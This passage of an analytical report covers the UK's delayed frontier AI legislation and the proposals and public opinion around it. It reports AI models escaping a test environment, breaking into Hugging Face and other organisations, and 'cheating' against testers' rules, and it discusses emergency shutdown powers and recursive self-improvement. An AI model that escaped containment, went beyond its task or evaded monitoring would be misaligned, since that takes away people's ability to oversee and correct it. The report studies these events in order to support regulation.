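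The most specific evidence about the bill itself comes from anonymous sources. Labour sources told the Guardian in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it until at least the summer to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, told clients that Britain might be aligning itself with Washington, but it also cited the Guardian, so it is not independent evidence. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the bill's absence was connected to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk, but she did not claim that it was.

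The dates only partly fit this explanation. The draft bill had already failed to appear by the end of 2024, before Trump took office, although he had won the election in November and ministers may have been waiting to see what he would do. In June 2025, Kyle promised a broader law than before, which was unlikely to please Washington unless the promise was mainly meant to delay the decision.

American pressure probably contributed to the delay in early 2025. No published document or named minister confirms it.

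### Company lobbying

The official record of meetings shows that AI companies had far more access to ministers than anyone who wanted a law. In City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, Miotti, the head of ControlAI, accused the companies of lobbying governments "to stall regulation" by claiming that it would crush innovation.

Companies' access to ministers is well documented, but no letter, minute or witness has come to light connecting a company's request to a minister's decision on the bill. Without such evidence, nobody can show that lobbying stopped the law.

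Companies can also influence a government without making specific demands. A planned data centre involving OpenAI and the British firm Nscale was one of the first big projects in the AI Growth Zones. According to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, OpenAI pulled out earlier in 2026, citing regulation and high energy costs. Narayan, then a junior minister, disputed that British rules and electricity prices were prohibitive. Britain had no law on frontier models at the time, so OpenAI must have been objecting to other regulation. Even so, losing a flagship investment would make a minister more cautious about adding rules.

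Businesses did not all agree, however. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that after the 2026 King's Speech, industry groups welcomed the sandboxes but complained that companies still lacked clarity about the wider rules. Some companies may prefer a clear law to years of speculation about one.

### The copyright dispute

Parliament's main dispute over AI was about the Data (Use and Access) Bill, although most of the bill dealt with other uses of data. In December 2024 the government consulted on letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the copyright owner objected, which infuriated musicians, writers and publishers. In the Lords, peers led by the crossbencher Baroness Kidron repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, and the government repeatedly used its Commons majority to remove their amendments.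 The dispute lasted until June 2025.

Kyle announced his "comprehensive" bill that same month, while the two Houses were still arguing. TechMarketView and Tech Monitor both report him saying that the bill would deal with copyright as well as safety, so the evidence here comes from the responsible minister and not only from anonymous sources. The concession was also useful to ministers, because they could tell peers that a better opportunity to legislate was coming.

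The dispute also made a short bill riskier. Almost any bill on large language models would have left peers room to propose amendments about training data, so ministers would have faced the same dispute again. This is an inference from parliamentary procedure, and no minister gave it as a reason.

Copyright therefore best explains the delay of June 2025. It doesn't explain why the bill was already late by then, or why it was missing again in May 2026, almost a year after the data bill became law. Liz Kendall had also replaced Kyle, the minister who made the promise, in September 2025. City AM reported that she was "especially worried" about teenagers using chatbots, which had led her to order a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act. This was a present harm to an identifiable group, and she could respond by amending an existing law.

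The bill most likely failed to appear because it had no deadline and no powerful sponsor, and a different obstacle arose each time ministers might have introduced it. Trump's return to office made it diplomatically awkward, the copyright dispute then made it larger and more controversial, and after that a new minister had other priorities. The warnings gave ministers a reason to act, but delay did them little political harm, since only a few MPs and peers complained and most voters had probably never heard of the promise.

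### The government's case for waiting

Ministers never formally withdrew the promise. They defended the delay on three grounds, and each has some force.

One argument against a new law was that existing regulators could already act. City AM reported that DSIT insisted AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace with the technology. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, understands banking better than a new AI regulator would, and it preferred working with firms over rushed legislation. A general AI statute might also duplicate rules that already apply.

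They also argued that nobody knew how the technology would develop, and a law written too early can quickly become outdated. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. That was a reasonable measure when a model's ability depended mainly on the scale of its training. Developers then found they could also improve results by letting a model do more computing while it works on an answer, which the threshold does not count. A British Act with a similar threshold could have missed a dangerous model or covered a harmless one until Parliament found time to amend it.

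The third argument was that voluntary testing worked, since AISI had tested dozens of models without legal powers. Cooperating companies can also agree to things that are hard to write into a statute, such as not keeping logs of AISI's tests. Under a legal duty, a company might hand over only what the law required. Most of these companies build their models in the United States, so a British regulator's main threat would be to keep a model off the British market, which would also deprive British users of it.

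### The reply from supporters of a statute

Supporters of a law answered that these regulators oversee how organisations use AI, not how developers build it. Labour had made a similar point in its manifesto, calling regulators "currently ill-equipped to deal with the dramatic development of new technologies". The Computer Weekly article added that the government itself had said it needed new primary legislation on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and its proposed AI testing scheme. If so, it would be hard for ministers to argue that existing law was enough.

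Parliament can also write a law that is easier to update. An Act could create the duty to submit models for testing and let ministers set the threshold by regulation, much as the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them extend the Online Safety Act to AI-generated content. This would largely address the worry about outdated thresholds, but it would reduce scrutiny by MPs and peers, a complaint critics also made about the government's sandboxes.

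The disagreement over voluntary testing is harder to settle, because cooperation had produced many tests but gave the government no remedy if a company changed its mind, as Anthropic later did over Claude Mythos 5.1. Lord Tarassenko's proposal to put AISI on a statutory footing would have addressed this without banning anything. Jonathan Berry, a Conservative and former AI minister, went further and wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" that would require models above a certain level of power to undergo testing and have an off switch. According to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*, the campaign that he and more than 100 other parliamentarians supported sought mandatory testing standards, a watchdog for AI in the public sector and international limits on superintelligence. The same report cites Bengio's view that governments are far behind the developers.

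Others thought a law would help business. Computer Weekly's article quoted Erin Young of the Institute of Directors as saying that good governance "isn't a brake pedal". It also cited Britain's sandbox for financial technology, which almost 100 other jurisdictions have copied, as proof that regulation and innovation can go together. This example is only partly relevant because the sandbox helped start-ups through existing rules, whereas a frontier AI law would create new ones.

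Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, warned that "wait and see" inevitably becomes "whack-a-mole", with ministers dealing with each problem separately after it appears. The government's record partly supports her warning, since it legislated on deepfakes, reviewed the rules on chatbots and argued about copyright but left the question of frontier models open. But responding to known harms one at a time can also produce clearer laws, and the deepfake offences at least became law.

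How dangerous it is to delay a law depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible. Parliament can learn from fraud or discrimination caused by a badly regulated model and pass a better law, but it may have no chance to learn if Hinton is right about the risk of extinction. Ministers said they accepted that the most serious risks needed study, but their policy of waiting made sense only if the danger would become visible in time for Parliament to act.

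### What Burnham inherited

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, after Starmer resigned. Labour had still not fulfilled its manifesto pledge to legislate on AI, and Burnham could have revived it without a new mandate because Labour MPs had been elected on it. But the government had not published a draft bill, and it had settled its legislative programme only two months earlier.

He also inherited AISI, which had much more expertise than in 2024 but still no legal powers. The investment fund and the Growth Zones gave the government a stake in the industry's success, although OpenAI had already abandoned one of the largest projects. The Straits Times also reported a worry that the US government had shown it was willing to cut off foreign access to the most advanced models. This strengthened the case for a legal right to test those models, but also gave ministers a reason not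 to provoke the US government or American companies.

Burnham's stated priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care, and he had said little about AI. He promoted Narayan, who had been the minister for AI for the last ten months of the delay. Breese reported that by October Narayan was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

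## What changed in Westminster between July and December 2026?

On 16 July 2026, four days before Burnham became prime minister, a peer asked the government about AI legislation. The minister's first answer, recorded in Hansard, was mainly about growth. The minister promised a "regulation for growth Bill" to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI, then mentioned AISI's work. Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a place in Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

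By 30 November he was telling MPs that AI had reached a tipping point. In the four months before that, AI companies disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations, researchers and company heads gave new warnings, and a cyberattack disrupted a government department. The government changed its language and its plans for international talks a great deal, but still did not promise a law on frontier AI.

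### The laboratory incidents

The Hugging Face break-in became public the month Burnham took office. OpenAI later found that its models had also used login details exposed online to reach other services, according to Mondaq. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests, and it found that its models had compromised three organisations.

OpenAI's models escaped a controlled environment. Anthropic's models seem to have had internet access because Anthropic and its evaluation partner misunderstood each other, and there was no sign of the models trying to get out. Better rules for setting up tests might have prevented Anthropic's mistake, but preventing OpenAI's would also have required containment that could hold a model trying to get around it.

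AISI had been studying related behaviour that it calls cheating, in which a model pursues something outside its task or breaks rules its testers gave it. The institute's research suggests that as models become more capable, their cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging, particularly in cybersecurity.

In the Lords debates of January 2026, supporters of regulation relied heavily on the names of worried scientists. After July they could also point to real organisations that AI models had attacked, with evidence from the companies themselves. But these incidents did not immediately change government policy, as ministers showed in September when a Labour MP asked them to support a ban.

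### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel had wanted this law well before the incidents. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) made the case in December 2025 that AI companies were openly trying to build systems they did not know how to control, and that Labour had let "competing priorities" delay the law in its manifesto. It proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the likely regulator.

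The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill that Sobel introduced, and a version was online by May 2026. ControlAI published the bill on 7 September, when Parliament's agenda already listed it for the next day, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and Hinton appeared on *Newsnight* on the 9th, so neither event prompted the bill. The July incidents also came after the draft, though they may have helped Sobel win attention for the bill.

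Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told MPs that "this is the least powerful or autonomous that AI systems will ever be". He had written in PoliticsHome that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

#### A definition based on outcomes

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security by defeating the "relevant human authorities" (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police).

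This avoids having to measure intelligence in court. A system that discovered new medicines faster than any chemist would not be covered unless it could also defeat the authorities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably not be covered either, because they got past a company's security, not the state's.

The word "can" in the definition is a difficulty because a court would have to decide what a system was capable of doing to the army or the police, preferably before the system had done it. The definition also does not require the system to act on its own. A hacking tool under human control might therefore count if it were powerful enough to disable part of the state, even though nobody would ordinarily call it superintelligent.

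The draft also regulates what it calls precursors, because a developer could finish such a system before anyone had proved what it could do. One precursor is computing power, and its biggest suppliers would have to record who used it, how much and, where known, for what purpose. Developers would also have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or create dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. They might have to filter their training data, for example, or make sure that training did not reward those skills.

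The draft also makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research, the banned activity closest to the recursive self-improvement that Hubinger and Coxon warned about. The offence applies when an AI system has "material autonomy", meaning that it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. A company could still use AI to write code or run experiments if people approved the plans first. The rule would be hard to enforce if approval became a formality, with engineers approving proposals they had no time to read.

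A person who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate the model's weights, code and hardware, and would normally order their destruction. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

The bill would affect more than superintelligence. If a developer's work materially improved one of the listed skills, the court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The developer's guilt would then depend on whether it had considered that risk properly. General-purpose models that become better at programming also tend to become better at hacking, so the presumption could apply to almost any new frontier model built in Britain. Supporters could reply that this is intentional, because a law that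 applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late.

The clause that sets fines for developers who ignore the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one about a minister's duty to review the rules. A bill committee could easily correct faults like that, but the bill's territorial limit would be harder to fix. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence "within the United Kingdom", where it would most obviously affect Google DeepMind, and to secure progress towards an international ban. It would not have stopped OpenAI from running its tests in the United States.

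### The letter to Burnham and the refusal

The government turned the bill down on the day Sobel introduced it. However, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. They had published no such measure on frontier models by the end of November.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The country that holds the presidency sets the year's agenda for the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith signed, as did Liberal Democrats and Scottish nationalists.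 The government again declined to support the bill.

The letter showed that the proposal had support across parties, but it was not an independent reaction to the week's interviews. ControlAI had drafted the bill and published the letter, and at least two signatories, Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, had signed its campaign statement months earlier. The letter went further than that statement, which had not called for a ban.

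Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called on 14 September for a broader AI bill. The two proposals were different, but they were not independent signs of pressure on ministers, because Sobel was involved in both.

Other politicians responded more directly to the warnings. After Hubinger's estimate spread, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter to Burnham and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, calling for the United Nations to intervene. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports his argument that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. Either the companies are building something they believe could kill people, or they are frightening the public about their own products, in which case a government would still want someone independent to check the claims.

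On 12 September Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, and he worried that within six to 12 months it could lead a swarm capable of taking over the entire internet. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reported that Musk and Altman supported his call for a slower pace. Angela Rayner, the communities secretary, welcomed the essay without committing to act on it, saying she was pleased that the companies were talking about the threats as well as the opportunities.

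Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to the AI minister on 16 September to ask about the government's approach. In his reply a week later, Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which allowed for either a bill or no new action.

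That month, Burnham committed to putting AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. He had refused the domestic ban that the MPs and peers wanted, but the G20 was the forum they had suggested for an international agreement.

### The power to switch AI off

The government also rejected a more limited proposal, the emergency shutdown power that peers wanted to add to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The idea dated from March 2026, before the laboratory incidents.

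The secretary of state could have used this "last resort" power only in circumstances such as a problem with a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The power could also have included closing premises. Unlike Sobel's bill, the amendments would not have stopped anyone from building a model.

The Cabinet Office objected that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This objection is strong if the dangerous model is running in California or many people already have copies, but much weaker if the model is running in a British data centre. The government's inability to block access abroad is no reason for it to lack the power to do so in Britain.

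Supporters would still have to show that the power would work in time. A minister would need to know which data centre was running the system, and be able to close it without cutting off hospitals or banks that used it. The system might also have copied itself elsewhere before the order arrived. These problems are a reason to prepare the power carefully, with a register of large data centres and regular exercises, rather than proof that it would be useless.

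Mondaq instead concluded from the government's refusal that a shutdown power needs international agreement on when and how to use it. Burnham's own position moved closer to this view. In November he asked other countries to accept that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, a principle his government had declined to put into British law.

### Lake's debate and the second reading

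Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, wanted the Commons to debate restrictions on superintelligence and binding rules for the most powerful systems. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced the debate for 26 October, but it took place on 19 November. It was a backbench business debate, which lets MPs outside the government choose the subject but cannot force ministers to legislate.

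Lake explained his reasons beforehand. He said that AI could help the economy, public services and science, but that companies were racing to build systems able to "outcompete humanity" and regulation had not kept up. He cited the reports of AI systems hacking companies and breaching government systems, and the warning from "one engineer who recently left Anthropic", evidently Coxon. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that the breached government systems belonged to Australia and the United States.

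Coxon's interviews had therefore reached the Commons, though as one argument among several. Lake put the incidents first. They meant he didn't have to ask MPs to rely solely on the prediction of a 27-year-old engineer most of them had never heard of. Coxon's prediction, in turn, may have kept the incidents from sounding like an ordinary computer security problem.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. Six days later, Lake said that his debate was the first on the regulation of advanced AI ever held in the Commons chamber. If he was right, MPs did not debate the bill on the 13th. That would be normal for a bill of this kind, because bills from the annual ballot of backbenchers take priority on most of the available Fridays. When time runs out, a single MP can stop any remaining bill from going forward by shouting "object". There is no sign that Sobel's bill made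 progress, and No 10's announcement at the end of the month did not mention it.

### "Guardrails for Growth"

In mid-November Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, the most detailed proposal for a British AI law. The report presented regulation as a condition of economic growth. The committee calculated from international productivity estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that businesses, especially small ones, would be more willing to adopt AI if they trusted the safeguards, and that Britain could sell its expertise in testing AI to other countries.

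Former employees of AI companies had told the committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers and Law. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

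The report identified ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It found that nobody has a statutory right to examine a model, and that companies do not have to report accidents or near misses or have independent experts verify their safety claims. It also found that no public body can stop unsafe development, and that people harmed by AI and staff who speak out have few protections. The committee noted that some models cannot be recalled once people have copied and shared them widely.

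The committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill that would create a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training or testing, block a release and suspend a service. The July incidents show why the committee wanted the rules to apply during development. The models involved did their damage in tests, before a regulator with powers only over products on sale could have acted.

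The committee would have ministers decide how much risk society should accept, AISI provide the technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the limits. The LabourList proposal would instead make AISI the regulator. If the two are separate, companies may speak more openly to AISI's scientists, who could not fine them, but a new regulator would have to compete with AISI and the laboratories for the same few experts.

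The committee asked for the bill in the next parliamentary session. No new King's Speech was expected before late 2027, so the government could have accepted every recommendation and still waited a year to introduce the bill. The committee wanted ministers to publish objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, and it warned that international talks must not delay safeguards at home.

### What Burnham announced

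Burnham went before the Liaison Committee on 30 November, days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity suggested AI tools had been used, but that payments were continuing and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

Later in the hearing, Byrne asked how the government would protect the country from AI-enabled attacks and from systems advancing faster than people could make them safe. Burnham replied that he wanted MPs to see the day as the start of "a new conversation about AI", and read from AISI's letter. Byrne published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

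In the same answer he said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers, which could have been as small as five reports in those six months and six in November, or as large as 500 and 5,000. Months of news about AI may also have made organisations quicker to suspect it and more willing to report it.

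#### The letter from AISI

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not claim to know how far this would go or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement.

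UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico, adds that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. This matters more for policy than the general warning that capabilities could outrun control. Successive governments had said they would legislate when the need became clear, but if the institute is right, the clearest evidence could arrive after the best time to act. Ministers therefore cannot safely treat the absence of such evidence as a reason to wait, although this does not prove that Parliament should legislate immediately.

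The letter also said that several authorities and AI companies had warned that AI might already be crossing safety thresholds. Companies usually set these thresholds themselves. They are supposed to add stronger protections when a model crosses one, but no public body in Britain can make them do so.

#### Four guardrails and a G20 compact

Burnham set out four principles, which his office called guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and he suggested they might work inside the laboratories. Finally, AI should be a force for good, which he took to include keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

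Burnham wanted the G20 to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact" at the summit Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the preceding G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also told MPs that the King was bringing people together to discuss AI, following earlier work at the Ditchley Park conference centre. The Straits Times reported that he accepted the world could not wait until the summit to act.

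The G20 makes decisions by consensus, so Burnham needs the United States to agree. Associated Press (2026) contrasted his warning with the position of Trump, who had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham attributed his own use of the word "guardrails" to Trump, perhaps to make the proposal easier for Washington to accept. Even if the G20 agreed to a compact, it would probably be a political promise, because G20 agreements are not normally legally binding.

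At home, the Prime Minister announced the Cabinet committee on AI. His office also pointed to the £500 million that the Budget had already provided, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but did not say how much of the money would go to testing frontier models.

### No promise of a frontier AI law

No 10 named only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was already considering. The government promised an amendment, but it would only commit ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. It was therefore unclear whether the bill, which No 10 presented as part of its response to the attack, would cover the department whose services had just gone offline.

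Byrne wrote that his committee's report already contained many of Burnham's principles. It did, but Burnham left out the legal powers that would make companies follow the principles.

| Subject | *Guardrails for Growth* | Burnham's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | A statutory right | A request for transparency and an offer of AISI's help |
| Independent checks | A regulator can require them | A principle for the G20 |
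| Incidents and near misses | A legal duty to report | A principle that developers should report incidents quickly |
| Unsafe systems | A regulator can pause training, block release or suspend a service | A principle that people should be able to step in |
| New frontier AI law | In the next parliamentary session | None promised |

Byrne also asked Burnham whether the companies would cooperate. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed. His reply was encouraging but did not address Byrne's example. An outside expert had apparently examined the company, yet the public still could not read all the findings.

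Not all opposition politicians pressed for more. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reported that Lake welcomed the plan for international talks and said that there was "no time to lose", because AI systems do not respect national borders. Lake also wanted binding domestic rules, which he had called for less than two weeks before. Burnham had not offered these, but Lake's reported response focused on the talks.

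Later that week a radio presenter asked Narayan about an expert who had said that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he said, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He argued that in the long term Britain could reduce the risks only by building the technology itself, in line with its own values, rather than depending on foreign companies. A supporter of Sobel's bill could share his worry but draw the opposite conclusion. More British developers would give Parliament more companies it could regulate, but they would also add competitors to the race that Coxon had complained about.

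### What moved the prime minister?

Burnham told MPs that the intervention had come from conversations with the laboratories and other leaders, and from AISI. He did not list Hinton, Coxon or any other independent researcher. His account of his motives may be incomplete, but he had little reason to hide the influence of a Nobel laureate. In 2023, Sunak had quoted the extinction statement in full to justify his own policy.

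The warnings of 2023 could still be having an effect through AISI. They may have helped to turn a taskforce for growth into an adviser that tests dangerous capabilities. Burnham quoted AISI three years later, called it "a global asset" and praised Sunak for setting it up.

The institute's letter probably did not change his mind. It is dated 29 November, the day before the hearing and the day after he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis. He told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before making his statement, and that conversations had been under way as part of G20 preparations. The letter more likely put what officials had already been telling him into a publishable form. It gave him evidence from people with no product to sell, which he could read aloud.

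The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions explains the urgency better than it explains the policy. It led directly to an investigation into its cause and to reviews of cyber defences across government, and it gave Burnham a British example that voters could understand. The Week reported that Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks. But the G20 commitment came two months before the attack. No one had suggested that the attackers had lost control of their AI tools, so the attack was also weak evidence for a principle about keeping humans in control.

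The prime minister also had a simpler political motive. The Week quoted Andrew McDonald of Politico, who thought that Downing Street needed to show it had "a grip on the issue" as frightening stories about AI became more common. The prime minister was due to appear before senior MPs days after an attack on a large department, so he would have had to say something about cybersecurity anyway. These pressures help explain why he spoke so forcefully that day, but not why he had already been collecting advice.

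The July incidents had a slower effect. Ministers already knew about them when they rejected both Sobel's bill and the shutdown power, so the incidents were not enough to produce a law. But they made later warnings easier to believe, and MPs cited them in most of their arguments that autumn. The September interviews had a similar effect. They influenced backbenchers such as Lake and may have contributed to the G20 commitment. Davies described Burnham's claim that Britain was "uniquely positioned" to broker cooperation as a response to "dire AI warnings". But hosting the G20 was an obvious opportunity, and Sobel had suggested using it before he introduced his bill.

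The influence of company heads is the best documented, because Burnham named the laboratories as a source and said that even they were becoming worried. His guardrails also resemble the principles in Amodei's second essay, published that November, which IBTimes UK says included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. They resemble Byrne's report just as closely, so it is unclear from their text which of the two Burnham followed. Amodei had written his principles for legislation and Byrne's committee had asked for a statute, but Burnham adopted ideas they both supported without including a law.

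## Do the warnings change what the British public thinks?

Most Britons were worried about AI well before September 2026, when Coxon resigned and Hinton gave his 10% answer on *Newsnight*. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, three-quarters said they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 adults that month, also concluded that the public was worried about AI and wanted it controlled.

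A high level of worry after the September warnings doesn't show that the warnings caused it. To measure change, a pollster has to ask similar samples the same question before and after the warnings.

### What repeated questions show

The clearest rise in public concern came in 2023. When YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the extinction statement of May 2023. No other cause had gained support since February 2022. AI was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

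The public had begun to see AI as a possible cause of extinction but did not think extinction itself any more likely. About one in ten thought it likely in their lifetime, no more than the year before. ChatGPT also came out between the two polls, so that spring's warnings probably did not cause the whole rise in concern about AI.

The effect of later coverage is harder to find. During the week of the Bletchley summit, YouGov asked Britons what they thought of first when AI came up. Its *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% thought of risks to humanity's survival, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs. These figures were essentially the same as in May, despite months of news about the extinction statement and the summit.

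Over the next three years, opinion slowly became more negative. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Only 29% said such products excited them, down eight points from a year earlier. Ipsos suggested that people may feel AI has not lived up to the hype.

Researchers at King's College London found a smaller change. The share of British adults who thought AI brought more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the study. If each poll had about 2,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points, so the four-point rise is only just large enough to be convincing.

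The September warnings cannot explain these changes, which all came earlier. Earlier warnings may have contributed, but so may worries about work. Around the time Burnham took office, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 percentage points in a year. One in three thought AI could put their own job at risk.

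In the week of the September warnings, YouGov published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The increase fits the longer trend, so it is weak evidence of a sudden change in public opinion.

An American poll series gives a better idea of what happened in September. Reuters and Ipsos had been asking Americans since March whether AI was having a negative effect on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36% thought so in August and 39% in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, the highest figure so far. But if the August sample was about the same size, chance could produce a gap of nearly four points, so opinion may not have changed. Most respondents (69%) said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

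| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, Britain) | 7%, February 2022 | 17%, mid-2023 |
| First thought about AI is the risk to humanity's survival (YouGov, Britain) | About 18%, May 2023 | 18%, week of the Bletchley summit |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, Britain) | 46%, 2023 | 38%, 2026 |
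| AI has more risks than benefits (King's College London, UK) | 48%, October 2023 | 52%, June 2026 |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos, United States) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

### How likely do people think extinction is?

On 10 September, the day after Hinton's interview, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question can't show whether the public agrees with Hinton. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might call it realistic because it could happen, or unrealistic because it probably won't.

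The word "concerned", which YouGov used in December 2025, is ambiguous in another way. People may say they are concerned because they think a disaster is likely, or because it would be terrible if it happened. The 75% who said they were concerned probably included many who thought one was unlikely.

Public First, a research company, offered more answer choices in a poll for Politico on 13–15 September. It questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Germany, Spain, France, Canada and the United States. The Ukrainian outlet Irtafax (2026) reported that between 55% and 65% in each country thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity or posed a significant or moderate risk of doing so. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or nonexistent.

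Those majorities depend on people who chose "moderate", about a quarter of respondents on average. Only 12% on average across the six countries thought humanity's destruction almost certain. The American figure was 17%, according to *Poll* (2026) by The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, so the other five countries, including Britain, averaged about 11%. Public First did not attach numbers to its labels, so Hinton's 10% could count as either a moderate or a significant risk.

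These figures and YouGov's from 2023 do not show that fear of extinction rose from about 10% to more than 55%, because YouGov asked whether extinction from any cause was likely within the respondent's lifetime. A person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely, so someone whose opinion never changed could have been in the minority in 2023 and the majority in 2026.

### How many people want a halt?

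LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that 69% of UK adults polled by Opinium later in September wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. For the most powerful systems, 37% wanted developers to pause until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted development to stop altogether.

The 37% who want a pause accept that development could continue once the safeguards exist, so they may be closer to people who want strict regulation than to those who want a permanent ban. A campaigner could correctly combine them with those who chose a complete stop and say that 55% want a halt, while an opponent could correctly say that 82% did not choose a complete stop.

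Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks, because AI was already advanced enough, and carrying on, because more powerful models would bring great benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, and support for carrying on from 30.6% to 39.8%. This is a harder test than Opinium's because respondents had to give something up.

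A milder proposal attracts less opposition. When Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans about slowing AI development, 55% called it a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

| Poll in 2026 | What people could support | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Opinium for King's College London, UK, April | Close regulation of AI companies, even if it slows development | About two-thirds |
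| Public First for Politico, six countries including Britain, September | A pause to reduce risks, instead of continuing for the benefits | 45–51% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, United States, September | Slower development | 55% |
| Opinium for LBC, UK, September | A pause until stronger safeguards exist | 37% |
| Opinium for LBC, UK, September | A complete stop | 18% |

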